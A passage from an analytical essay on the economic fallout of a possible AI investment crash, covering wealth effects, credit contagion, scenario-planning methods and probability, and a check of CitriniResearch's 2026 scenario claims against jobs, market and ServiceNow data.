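The IMF measures these losses against its central forecast, in which the world economy grows by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Kurtenbach reported that this forecast already assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate. The losses would be larger if measured against a future in which the boom continued at full speed.

In January, the IMF expected an AI correction to reduce growth by about 0.4 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The October figure is about three times as large, but the IMF may have assumed a more severe crash, so the danger itself may not have tripled.

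A later crash could do more damage because there would be more AI investment to lose. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, 凤凰网 reported. That averages 3.6% of output a year, or about a quarter of one year's output in total. Such spending would bring the AI boom close to the size of Britain's railway boom in the 1840s.

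### What bank stress tests can miss

Testing banks one at a time can miss losses that spread through markets. For example, a fund that has lost money on AI loans might sell a supermarket's bonds to raise cash. If the sale pushes down the price of those bonds, an insurer that owns them also loses money, even if it never invested in AI.

The ECB's private-credit simulation in May 2026 allowed for such price falls. In December 2025, the Bank of England began an exercise that asks banks and private-market investors how they would respond to a downturn. The Bank can then check whether their plans are compatible. For example, ten funds might each expect to sell $5 billion of loans in a crisis when there are buyers for only $10 billion in total.

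### How much people cut their spending

The wealth effect is the change in people's spending when the value of what they own rises or falls. Someone whose retirement savings drop from $500,000 to $350,000 might put off buying a car even if her salary hasn't changed. Economists commonly estimate that Americans spend about 2 to 5 cents less each year for every dollar they lose on shares. At 3 cents, she would spend $4,500 less a year.

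If American households lost $20 trillion, they would cut their spending by $400 billion a year (1.3% of output) at 2 cents per dollar lost, or by $1 trillion (3.3%) at 5 cents. Gopinath estimated that consumption growth would fall by 3.5 percentage points, which implies a little over 3 cents per dollar. American output growth would then be about two points lower, before any fall in investment.

Perkins also arrives at about 2%, but his estimate starts with lower investment, and the fall in data-centre building could account for most or all of that 2%. The two figures are therefore similar partly by coincidence. If both were right about the part of the economy they examined, output could fall by around 4%, as much as in the 2007–09 recession.

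Adding them together probably overstates the damage, because Gopinath assumed a deeper fall in share prices and the Federal Reserve would probably cut interest rates. But the wealth effect would still matter in Perkins's scenario. If American households bore $15 trillion of the $20 trillion loss and spent 3 cents less for each dollar they lost, their spending would fall by $450 billion a year, or 1.5% of output.

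Donovan expects a fairly small wealth effect because share ownership is concentrated. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares, and someone with $20 million can lose $5 million without changing how she lives. But the highest-earning tenth account for almost half of consumer spending, so even small cutbacks in their spending would matter. Concentrated ownership therefore makes the wealth effect harder to predict, and the effect may not be small.

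The effect could also be weaker after a short boom. A couple whose savings rose by $200,000 in two years may not have spent any of the gain yet, so they would have less reason to cut back when it vanished than a retired couple who had already begun to spend it.

### How far the debt problem spreads

The scenarios also differ in how far credit problems spread beyond AI. Schroders describes a fall in investment and confidence without a major credit crisis. Oliver Wyman's *How An AI Bubble Burst Could Shake Global Financial Markets* (2026) considers both an equity crash and a crash made worse by debt. It cites JP Morgan's estimate that AI data centres, energy projects and suppliers will need more than $6 trillion of funding by 2030, and notes that a growing share comes from borrowing. Oliver Wyman is a consultancy that advises banks on such risks, so it benefits if they take the warning seriously.

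Perkins thinks the rest of the private sector is healthy enough to contain the damage. Private debt as a share of output has risen by less than 10 percentage points in this boom, which he considers closer to the late 1980s than to the years before 2008. A household with little debt can keep paying its mortgage after its shares fall, so the losses are less likely to reach its bank.

S&P Global assumes that banks become much less willing to lend. The drop in lending could easily exceed the original credit losses. If banks with $13 trillion of loans reduced their lending by 3%, borrowers would lose $390 billion of credit, twice Perkins's highest estimate of losses from defaults. Most of those borrowers might have nothing to do with AI.

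Donovan worries about smaller banks that lend to AI companies or hold their deposits. Social media could encourage a run on such a bank, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, so he wants central banks and regulators to offer support quickly and clearly. His mild scenario depends on that support working. Georgieva describes a more severe case in which losses spread through AI companies that have borrowed heavily and invested in one another, then reach foreign owners of AI assets.

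### How freely central banks can act

The mild scenarios rely heavily on lower interest rates. In Schroders' bust, the Federal Reserve cuts its rate below neutral, the level that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Perkins thinks lower rates would help the housing market and also poorer households, since high inflation and expensive loans have held back their spending. He points out that cheap credit after the dot-com crash soon contributed to a housing boom. That precedent supports the case for a mild recession, but the recovery could still be risky, because the housing boom ended in the much worse crisis of 2007–09.

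Inflation could delay the cuts. Kurtenbach reported that the IMF expects global inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. A bust would probably lower inflation, but Perkins, Donovan and the IMF expect a weaker dollar, which would make imports more expensive for Americans. If the dollar lost 10% and foreign suppliers passed on half of that, a $100 imported part would cost about $105.

In past crises, investors often bought dollars because they considered American government bonds safe. Perkins thinks this is less likely after an AI bust, because the trouble would start in the United States and European or Japanese investors could buy their own governments' bonds instead. He expects European shares to do better than American ones after the initial panic. S&P Global, by contrast, lists Europe and the Asia-Pacific region as the hardest-hit places outside the United States.

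### Whether the productivity gains survive

A crash does less lasting damage to the economy if people keep using AI and finding better ways to work with it. Georgieva estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth each year over the next decade. If the United States gained that much, it would make up the 2% of output it loses in Perkins's scenario in four years. If companies abandoned their AI projects and AI added nothing to growth, the economy might never make up the loss.

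Donovan expects large companies to keep using the AI they have already paid for, and investment to continue more slowly. He thinks AI's usefulness should limit the economic damage. This seems plausible for software that already saves people time, but less certain for projects that still need years of investment before they can earn anything.

Successful AI could also make the recession worse for workers. Perkins thinks the greatest additional risk is that companies would respond to a crash by automating more of their work to save money. He argues that companies pushed hardest to automate with internet technology during the 2009 recession, not during the boom. If output fell and took two years to recover while productivity grew by 2% a year, companies would then need about 4% fewer hours of work than before the recession, so many of the lost jobs might not come back.

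Schroders' "AI Boom" scenario has a similar problem even though AI companies succeed. After a pause, companies rush to install AI, self-driving vehicles and robots. Prices rise quickly for some goods because suppliers can't meet demand, but slowly for housing and many services because people who have lost their jobs spend less.

The government also loses revenue because about three-quarters of federal taxes come from labour and only about a quarter from companies. For example, if labour taxes bring in $75 and company taxes $25, a 10% fall in labour taxes loses $7.50, and company taxes have to rise by 30% to replace it. Schroders expects governments to need more tax from companies and perhaps a complete overhaul of taxes and spending. It also doubts that governments would let companies adopt AI so quickly.

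## Can a scenario serve as a forecast?

The crash scenarios described so far include prices, dates and job losses, but few include probabilities. Scenario writing began as a way to prepare for events whose probability nobody could calculate. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote scenarios about how a nuclear war might start and how each side might respond. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so there was no record from which to calculate the odds, but governments still had to decide what weapons and shelters to build.

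### Oil scenarios at Shell

The oil company Shell adapted the method for business, and Ted Newland and Pierre Wack shaped it there during the 1970s. According to a 2013 article in Harvard Business Review, senior executives had the first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971. Shell's planners considered what oil-exporting governments wanted. Some would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising production. That made a sharp price rise plausible, and in 1973–74 the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

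Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that planning from forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous from the early 1970s. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) recounts his observation that forecasts tend to be wrong when people need them most. For example, a forecaster who extends the recent trend may be right for nine years and then miss a crash in the tenth.

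Wack, quoted in Rohrbeck Heger's consultancy page *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019), thought scenarios had two purposes. One was protective, to understand risks in advance. The other, which he considered more important in the long run, was to discover options that managers hadn't noticed. CitriniResearch's memo is mostly protective. In the preface, CitriniResearch hopes that readers will be better prepared for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes.

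A scenario can help investors find weaknesses even if nobody knows how likely it is. The managers of a pension fund might ask whether they could pay next year's pensions if shares fell 38% and their private-credit funds restricted withdrawals. If they couldn't, that is worth knowing whether the chance of such a year is 2% or 20%.

The odds of a crash matter again once protection costs money. Suppose holding extra cash costs the fund $5 million a year in lost returns and would save it $50 million in a crash. The cash is worth holding if the chance of a crash is above 10% a year, but the managers can't work out that chance from the scenario. The business magazine strategy+business observed that most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them, and this may be one reason why.

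Shell's success with oil is also weak evidence that scenarios predict well, because its planners wrote several futures and people remember the one that resembled what happened.

### Writing as if from the future

CitriniResearch wrote its memo in the past tense, as if from June 2028. Planners use this device because it makes people explain how something happened instead of arguing about whether it will. A manager can simply say no when asked whether the company's largest customer might leave, but has to think of a reason when told that it is 2028 and the customer has left.

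In 1989, the researchers Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested how this affects people's explanations. They asked people to explain events set in the past or the future, and presented some as certain and others as only possible. People gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, when the event was certain. Whether it was set in the past or the future made little difference. The past tense therefore seems to work because it removes doubt about the outcome.

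The experiment compared the explanations people produced and didn't test whether those explanations would prove correct. It supports using the technique to find more ways a crash could happen, but it doesn't show that a memo written as if from 2028 is more accurate than one written from 2026.

The same certainty can mislead readers. Someone who finishes CitriniResearch's memo has read dozens of reasons why a crash would happen and hardly any why it might not. A second memo with the same date could correct some of this, for example by reporting that unemployment is 4.5% in June 2028 and explaining why the layoffs of 2026 didn't spread.

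### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding a detail to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, or at best leaves its chances unchanged, but people often judge the more detailed prediction to be more likely. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen.

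The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The second estimate should not have been higher, because the suspension happens whenever both events do, and it could also have followed a spy scandal or a war somewhere else. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers.

Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen. For example, if an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations 40% of the time, the chance of both is 0.4%. But the 40% comes to mind easily and raises people's estimates.

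They found more evidence for this by asking 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead gave the age of another, unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the mistake. A detail is more persuasive when it seems to explain something else in the story. CitriniResearch's memo is full of such links. Layoffs explain weak spending, weak spending explains more layoffs, and both explain the loan defaults.

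A scenario made up of many likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A critic can also misuse this calculation. Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a chance well below 100%. The chance given to each step also has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Trouble at life insurers may be unlikely today, but it would be much more likely after software companies had defaulted on loans the insurers held.

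A fair estimate of a scenario's probability counts only the steps its conclusion needs. The essay *Burdensome Details* recommends asking where each specific detail in a story came from. In the memo, Mastercard's shares fall 9% on a particular day in April 2027. The argument would be unaffected if they fell 4% in June instead, but it would fail if professionals kept their jobs.

### Many routes to a crash

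A crash can be much more likely than any single scenario for one. Dario Perkins lists six possible triggers, from weak revenue to a security incident. Suppose each has a 4% chance of causing a crash within two years. The chance of at least one crash is then about 22% (1 − 0.96⁶) if the triggers are independent, but only 4% if they all happen together or not at all. The true figure depends on how much they overlap.

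Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities by imagining scenarios "can be highly misleading", partly because people tend to think an outcome is more likely if a neat sequence of likely steps would produce it than if it is equally probable but could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who reads only the memo might therefore overestimate the chance of its particular crisis and underestimate the chance of a crash of some kind.

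They also thought scenarios were useful for showing that an outcome is possible and for setting limits on its probability. An investor who gives the memo's full sequence a 3% chance can't consistently give a market crash less than 3%, and must also add the probability of a crash happening in other ways.

### What a sharp price rise can predict

Another way to estimate the odds is to count how often earlier booms ended in crashes. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) did this in *Bubbles for Fama* to test a claim by Eugene Fama, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. They looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more within the next two years.

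The research found 40 such booms between 1928 and 2012, and 21 ended in a crash. The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the boom. The table's figure for a random period comes from Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017), which discussed an earlier version of the research.

| Industry's gain beyond the market over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two |
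|---|---|
| Random two-year period | 14% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Fama was still partly right, because investors who bought after these booms didn't do unusually badly on average. Shares in the 21 industries that crashed fell by an average of 42% over the two years, while those in the other 19 rose by 46%. The average return across all 40 was about 0%, roughly the same as the market over those periods. Health companies' shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for another three years.

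The timing was hard to predict even when a crash did come. Shares in those 21 industries kept rising for an average of six months after they first met Greenwood and colleagues' test for a boom, and gained another 30%. Computer hardware met the test in March 1999. Shares worth $100 then rose to $213 over the next seventeen months, before falling to about $68. A fund manager who sold in March 1999 would have been right in the end, but might have lost many clients by then.

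Some other signs helped to distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't: share prices had become more volatile and risen faster towards the end, companies had issued more new shares, and newer firms had outperformed older ones. The record share sales by SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026 fit the pattern of heavier share issuance, but one sign isn't enough to predict a crash.

The 40 booms also provide less evidence than 40 independent cases would, because several belonged to the same episode. Four were part of the technology boom of the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues checked their results against 107 booms in 31 countries from 1987 to 2012 and found a similar crash rate, with 53 ending in crashes, but many of those booms overlapped too.

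The 53% applies to single industries that meet the test, so it isn't the chance of an AI-led market crash. AI companies are spread across several industries, such as chips, software and electrical equipment, and each industry would have to meet the test separately. A crash in one industry also isn't a crash in the whole market, which lost an average of 13% over two years in the 21 American cases.

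The method also suits the overpayment scenario much better than the displacement scenario. An investor can check whether chipmakers' shares have doubled. But in CitriniResearch's memo, the losses start at companies such as software suppliers and card issuers, whose shares needn't have boomed.

### The market's reaction to the memo

People's beliefs about a market can change the market, an effect called reflexivity. If enough investors sell a company's shares because they read that the price will collapse, the price falls even if the company's business hasn't changed. CitriniResearch published its memo on Sunday, February 22, 2026, and shares in many of the companies it named fell sharply the next day.

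Shares in the private-equity firm KKR fell 8.9%, American Express 7.2% and DoorDash 6.6%, according to KQ2, a local American news station. *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* (Vlastelica and Ford, 2026) reported losses of at least 6% at Blackstone and 4% or more at Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Vlastelica and Ford that "a literal work of fiction" had sent the market into a tailspin.

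Other news could explain much of the day's fall in stocks. President Trump had announced temporary tariffs of 15% that weekend, and Choe (2026) attributed the drop in the S&P 500 to them. Choe's Associated Press article, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, didn't mention the memo.

| What fell | By how much | Possible cause besides the memo |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.2% | Anthropic wrote that its coding tool could modernise old programs that run on IBM computers |
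| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Investors were already worried about loans to software companies |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | A snowstorm cancelled thousands of flights |
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | New tariffs |

Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, also warned that day that software companies could go bankrupt. IBM shares had their worst day since 2000, but Anthropic's post is a better explanation for the drop than the memo.

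The best evidence that the memo had some effect is the fall in the shares of the companies it named. If American Express shares usually lose 1.2% when the market loses 1%, the general fall would account for 1.2 points of their 7.2% loss and leave 6 points unexplained. But CitriniResearch had picked companies that looked vulnerable to AI, so their shares would probably have fallen more than others on any day when investors were nervous about AI. A better test would compare them with equally vulnerable companies that the memo didn't name.

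Investors had also been selling such companies before the memo came out. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 dropped 1.6% on February 12, when investors sold shares in companies they considered likely losers from AI. That fall was larger than the one after the memo. American shares were also briefly higher on the morning of February 23, although the memo had been public since the day before.

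The measured effect also depends on the dates chosen. The market recovered on Tuesday, so measuring over two days would show a smaller effect than measuring Monday alone. IBM, for example, gained 2.7% on Tuesday (Fortune, 2026), leaving it about 11% below Friday's price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the same difficulty with two Chinese AI models. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27. The reaction to the later Kimi K3 model was almost immediate. In both cases, other important news came out during those days.

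Krugman wrote that the memo may have contributed to the fall, but that it contained no new facts and reached investors who were already anxious. The Spokesman-Review reported that Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, thought the memo relied on "narrative and emotion rather than hard evidence" but could still turn out to be right. The fall showed that many investors were afraid of AI disruption, but it wasn't evidence that the disruption would happen.

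A warning can do lasting damage to a company that depends on people's confidence. A private-credit fund is more exposed than American Express, because frightened investors may ask for their money back, while American Express can keep processing payments after a bad day for its shares. But a warning can also prevent what it describes. If lenders respond to the memo by demanding more equity from software companies, a later wave of defaults will do less harm. Someone checking the memo in 2028 would then struggle to tell whether it had been a false alarm or a useful one. A one-day fall followed by a recovery is probably too small to have caused or prevented much damage.

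### How to make a scenario scoreable

A scenario is more useful as a forecast if it includes specific statistics, thresholds and dates. The memo does this quite often. For example, it has American job openings falling below 5.5 million in October 2026, and the ten-year government bond yield falling from 4.3% to 3.2% over the following four months. Readers can check these claims against published data, but they can't check whether output "never circulates through the real economy" without a definition of that phrase.

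The memo doesn't attach probabilities to its claims, though, so readers can count how many came true but can't tell whether CitriniResearch was too confident. An author could give a probability for each link in the chain. These numbers are invented:

1. There is a 20% chance that white-collar employment falls by at least 2% by the middle of 2027.
2. If it does, there is a 50% chance that defaults on software loans double within the next year.
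3. If both happen, there is a 40% chance that the S&P 500 falls 30% from its peak by the middle of 2028.

The whole chain has a 4% chance of happening. If white-collar employment falls by 2%, that chance rises to 20%, and investors have an early reason to prepare. If it doesn't, this route to a crash is ruled out, and the second and third estimates no longer apply. The share price could still fall 30% for another reason, and the chance of that needs a separate estimate.

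Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives a wave of software defaults an 80% chance and another gives it 30%. If the defaults happen, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.49. If they don't, the scores are 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. A bad forecaster can get lucky on a single event, so the comparison needs many predictions.

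### Rival scenarios with different signs

Evidence is most useful when it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. Strong AI revenue, for example, counts against overpayment, but readers can't use it to tell displacement from a boom without a crash.

| Indicator | Displacement | Overpayment | Boom without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Grows fast | Disappoints | Grows fast |
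| Data-centre spending | Stays high | Drops | Stays high |
| White-collar jobs | Fall before markets do | Fall after markets do | Hold up or recover |
| First large defaults | Software companies | Neoclouds and data-centre developers | Few |
| Price of renting AI chips | Stays firm | Drops | Stays firm |

Whether white-collar jobs or share prices fall first is especially useful evidence about the cause of a crash, because companies also lay people off in ordinary recessions. If unemployment rises only after AI shares crash, the layoffs don't show that AI caused the crash by replacing workers.

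Suppose an investor gives displacement a 10% chance, and thinks a sharp fall in white-collar job openings is 80% likely if displacement is under way and 40% likely if it isn't. If openings do fall sharply, the investor should raise the chance of displacement to about 18%, a much smaller change than the headlines might suggest. If the fall were equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

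Real events may also combine several scenarios. *Thinking through an AI bubble* sets out five possible aftermaths of a bust, including one in which AI companies collapse and research stalls for years, one in which new projects use the leftover equipment cheaply, and one in which governments take over much of the funding. The essay notes that different countries could follow different paths, or one country could pass through several in turn. A scorer should therefore grade the individual signs rather than try to pick the one scenario that came true.

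### A precedent in "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, has publicly graded its own detailed scenario, "AI 2027". The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first part of the scenario with what happened.

For each numerical prediction, it estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, the numbers moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

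The accuracy of the individual predictions varied a great deal. In the scenario, AI systems improved from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

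The overall grade depends partly on how the group averaged these results. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging every prediction separately gives a pace of 75% using the mean, or 84% using the median. The group preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gave 58% to 66%. That is sensible, but the group made this choice while grading its own work. It would be more convincing to choose the formula before the results are in.

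The group also used the grade to revise its expectations. At 65% of the original pace, the final surge of AI progress would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved this window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It has kept revising the dates since, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again.

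A crash scenario is harder to grade this way because a market crash either happens by a given date or doesn't, whereas unemployment can rise at 65% of the predicted speed. A slower pace could also change the outcome. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 28 months covered by CitriniResearch's memo would stretch to about 43, ending in September 2029 instead of June 2028. That would give workers another 15 months to find new jobs and Congress more time to act, which might prevent the crisis.

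The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% rate of full hits is hard to interpret without probabilities, because a rate that would be impressive for unlikely events would be poor for obvious ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay about AI and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for a grader to explain away a miss later.

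A forecast that is accurate about AI can still be wrong about AI companies' earnings. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. But the combined revenue of the leading AI developers was about twice what respondents had expected, according to the AI Futures Project. The revenue error matters more for the overpayment scenario, which depends mostly on sales.

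### Odds of an AI-led crash

Few forecasters have published odds of an AI-led crash. Joachim Klement, for example, forecasts that the S&P 500 will end 2027 at 5,000, but readers can't tell from that price level alone whether he puts the chance of a fall that large at 40% or 90%. The historical crash rates in *Bubbles for Fama* are a reasonable starting point for a single industry, but a forecaster would still have to adjust them for AI companies' earnings and debts.

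Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, can turn opinions into a probability. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the S&P 500 ends 2027 at least 30% below its peak, and it trades at $12. The price implies a chance of roughly 12%. The true chance might be lower, because some buyers would pay extra for protection against a crash, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

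A contract on an AI-led crash would also need a rule for deciding whether AI caused it. Requiring shares in chipmakers and hyperscalers to fall further than the rest of the market would work for the overpayment scenario. But in the displacement scenario, AI suppliers' shares might fall less than the rest of the market, and the contract would pay nothing in a crash that AI had caused. Traders would need a separate contract for displacement, perhaps one that also required a large fall in white-collar employment before the crash.

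## How do the scenario's dated claims compare with events so far?

By early December 2026, CitriniResearch's memo had proved roughly right about the AI boom and badly wrong about jobs and bond yields. Companies were spending on AI about as fast as in the memo's scenario, and the S&P 500 came close to the level it reaches in that scenario. But American employers had over two million more job openings than in the scenario, unemployment was 4%, and the government was paying more to borrow, rather than less as the memo had projected.

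Only nine of the 28 months the memo covers have passed. Most of its claims on defaults, unemployment and house prices are about 2027 or 2028.

### The American economy in late 2026

Axios reported in November that output, adjusted for inflation, grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. This means the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months and would grow by 4.3% if that pace continued for a year. Investment in AI and stronger consumer spending both helped.

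Productivity has grown more slowly than in the memo, where it grows faster than at any time since the 1950s. Matching that would take growth above the roughly 4% rise in output per hour in 2002. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in November that output per hour in businesses outside farming was up 2.1% from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

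Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November even though the number of jobs fell by 6,000. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The BLS also lowered its job-growth figures for September and October by a total of 78,000. Unemployment fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. If that million had all stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would be about 4.6%.

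Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and told clients that employers had almost nobody left to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) instead suggested that high interest rates and inflation might be making employers cautious. Neither explanation involves AI. The largest loss, 31,000 jobs, was in leisure and hospitality, while the layoffs in the memo start in offices.

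Employers had 7.739 million job openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). They hired 5.365 million people that month, 104,000 fewer than in September. Judging by openings, demand for workers looked strong, but unemployed people may not have found it easy to get a job.

The S&P 500 closed above 7,800 for the first time on October 6 (Randall, *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*, 2026). By December 4 it was at about 7,292, 6.5% below 7,800 (24/7 Wall St., *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally*, 2026). The yield on ten-year government bonds was 5.08% on December 2, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*, 2026).

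### ServiceNow's third quarter

The memo's most specific claim for 2026 is about ServiceNow's third-quarter results. In the scenario, growth in the company's new contracts slows from 23% to 14%, it announces plans to cut 15% of its staff, and its shares fall 18%.

The real ServiceNow published its results on October 28, and its shares fell more than 18% in after-hours trading, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3净利润同比下滑近45%至2.77亿美元 股价盘后跌超18%* (2026). That was almost exactly the figure in the memo, but the shares closed 26.5% lower the next day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop* (2026). By November 17 they had lost 38%, or about $59 billion of market value, according to Phillips's *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* (2026).

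The business was in much better shape than in the scenario. Subscription revenue grew by 21%, compared with 24.5% in the previous quarter (ServiceNow, 2026) and 21.5% a year earlier (ServiceNow, 2025). Customers gained through acquisitions probably raised these figures somewhat, but they still don't look like the results of a company whose clients are cancelling 15% of their licences.

Investors seem to have reacted mainly to the forecast. ServiceNow expected the revenue it had under contract for the next twelve months to grow by 18.5% in the fourth quarter, down from 21% in the third, according to EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Stock Falls $2.88 to Close at $99.37 on NYSE* (2026). The costs of its acquisitions had also reduced its operating margin from 17% to 9.5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). The memo's mechanism would slow contract growth, but so would ordinary competition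 or tighter budgets.

ServiceNow didn't cut 15% of its staff, or about 4,400 people. It laid off nearly 300 in California, about 1% of its workforce, according to 中财网's *ServiceNow加州裁近300人 AI转型加速优化结构* (2026). Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, said AI caused none of the company's layoffs but had let it avoid hiring 6,000 more people this year. Kobie (2026), in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, questions the 6,000 figure because the company grew by fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025.

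If even half of McDermott's figure is right, AI replaced about 3,000 hires that one company would otherwise have made, and layoff counts don't include them. If this were happening across the economy, job openings should have fallen, but they have risen.

### The claims due by early December

This table compares the memo's main claims for 2026 with what happened.

| Claim in the memo | Outcome | Source |
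|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500 is near 8,000 by October | Close: it passed 7,800 on October 6 | Randall |
| The Nasdaq passes 30,000 by October | Wrong for the Nasdaq Composite, close for the Nasdaq 100 | Xinhua; 24/7 Wall St. |
| GDP, before adjusting for inflation, grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate | Right: 4.3% plus inflation | Axios |
| Productivity grows at the fastest rate since the 1950s | Wrong: 2.1% over the year | BLS |
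| Hyperscalers spend $150–200 billion a quarter | Right: four planned up to $740 billion for 2026, or about $185 billion a quarter | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Real wages fall | Right over the latest year: pay rose 3.0% and prices 3.7% | Rainey |
| Job openings fall below 5.5 million | Wrong: 7.74 million | EconoTimes |
| The ten-year yield starts to fall from 4.3% | Wrong so far: 5.08% | Xinhua |
| ServiceNow's contract growth slows sharply | Partly right: from 21% to a forecast 18.5%, on a different measure | EconoTimes |
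| ServiceNow's shares fall 18% | Right about a large fall, but it was 26.5% | 24/7 Wall St. |
| ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff | Wrong: headcount was flat | Kobie |

CitriniResearch didn't specify which Nasdaq index it meant. The Composite, which people usually mean by "the Nasdaq", was at 24,689 on December 2. The Nasdaq 100, which contains only the largest companies, was at 29,561 on October 28 and had fallen 9% by December 4. A fall in the Composite from 30,000 to its December 2 level would have been about twice as large.

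The memo's correct claims were mostly the easier ones. For example, hyperscalers publish their spending plans in advance, so predicting their spending required less foresight than predicting job openings.

The error on job openings is especially large. In the memo, openings fall 15% in a year, from about 6.5 million to about 5.5 million, but there were actually about 7.8 million in October. The memo also has 1.7 unemployed people for every opening, which implies about 9.3 million unemployed, or roughly 5.5% of the labour force. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that the BLS counted 6.9 million in November, which is about 0.9 for every opening.

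White-collar hiring could still fall without the national total of vacancies showing it. If law firms and banks cut 500,000 vacancies while hospitals and builders added 800,000, the total would rise by 300,000. In the memo, vacancies in software, finance and consulting fall sharply in November and December 2026, while those in construction and health care hold up.

Some evidence points to trouble in these industries. Technology companies had laid off more people by August than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026), and 中财网 reported that Visa planned to cut about 2,600 jobs, or 7% of its staff. But layoff counts leave out hiring at other companies, so they can't show whether white-collar employment fell. A better test would be to track job advertisements by occupation through the end of the year.

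### Two ways to measure labour's share

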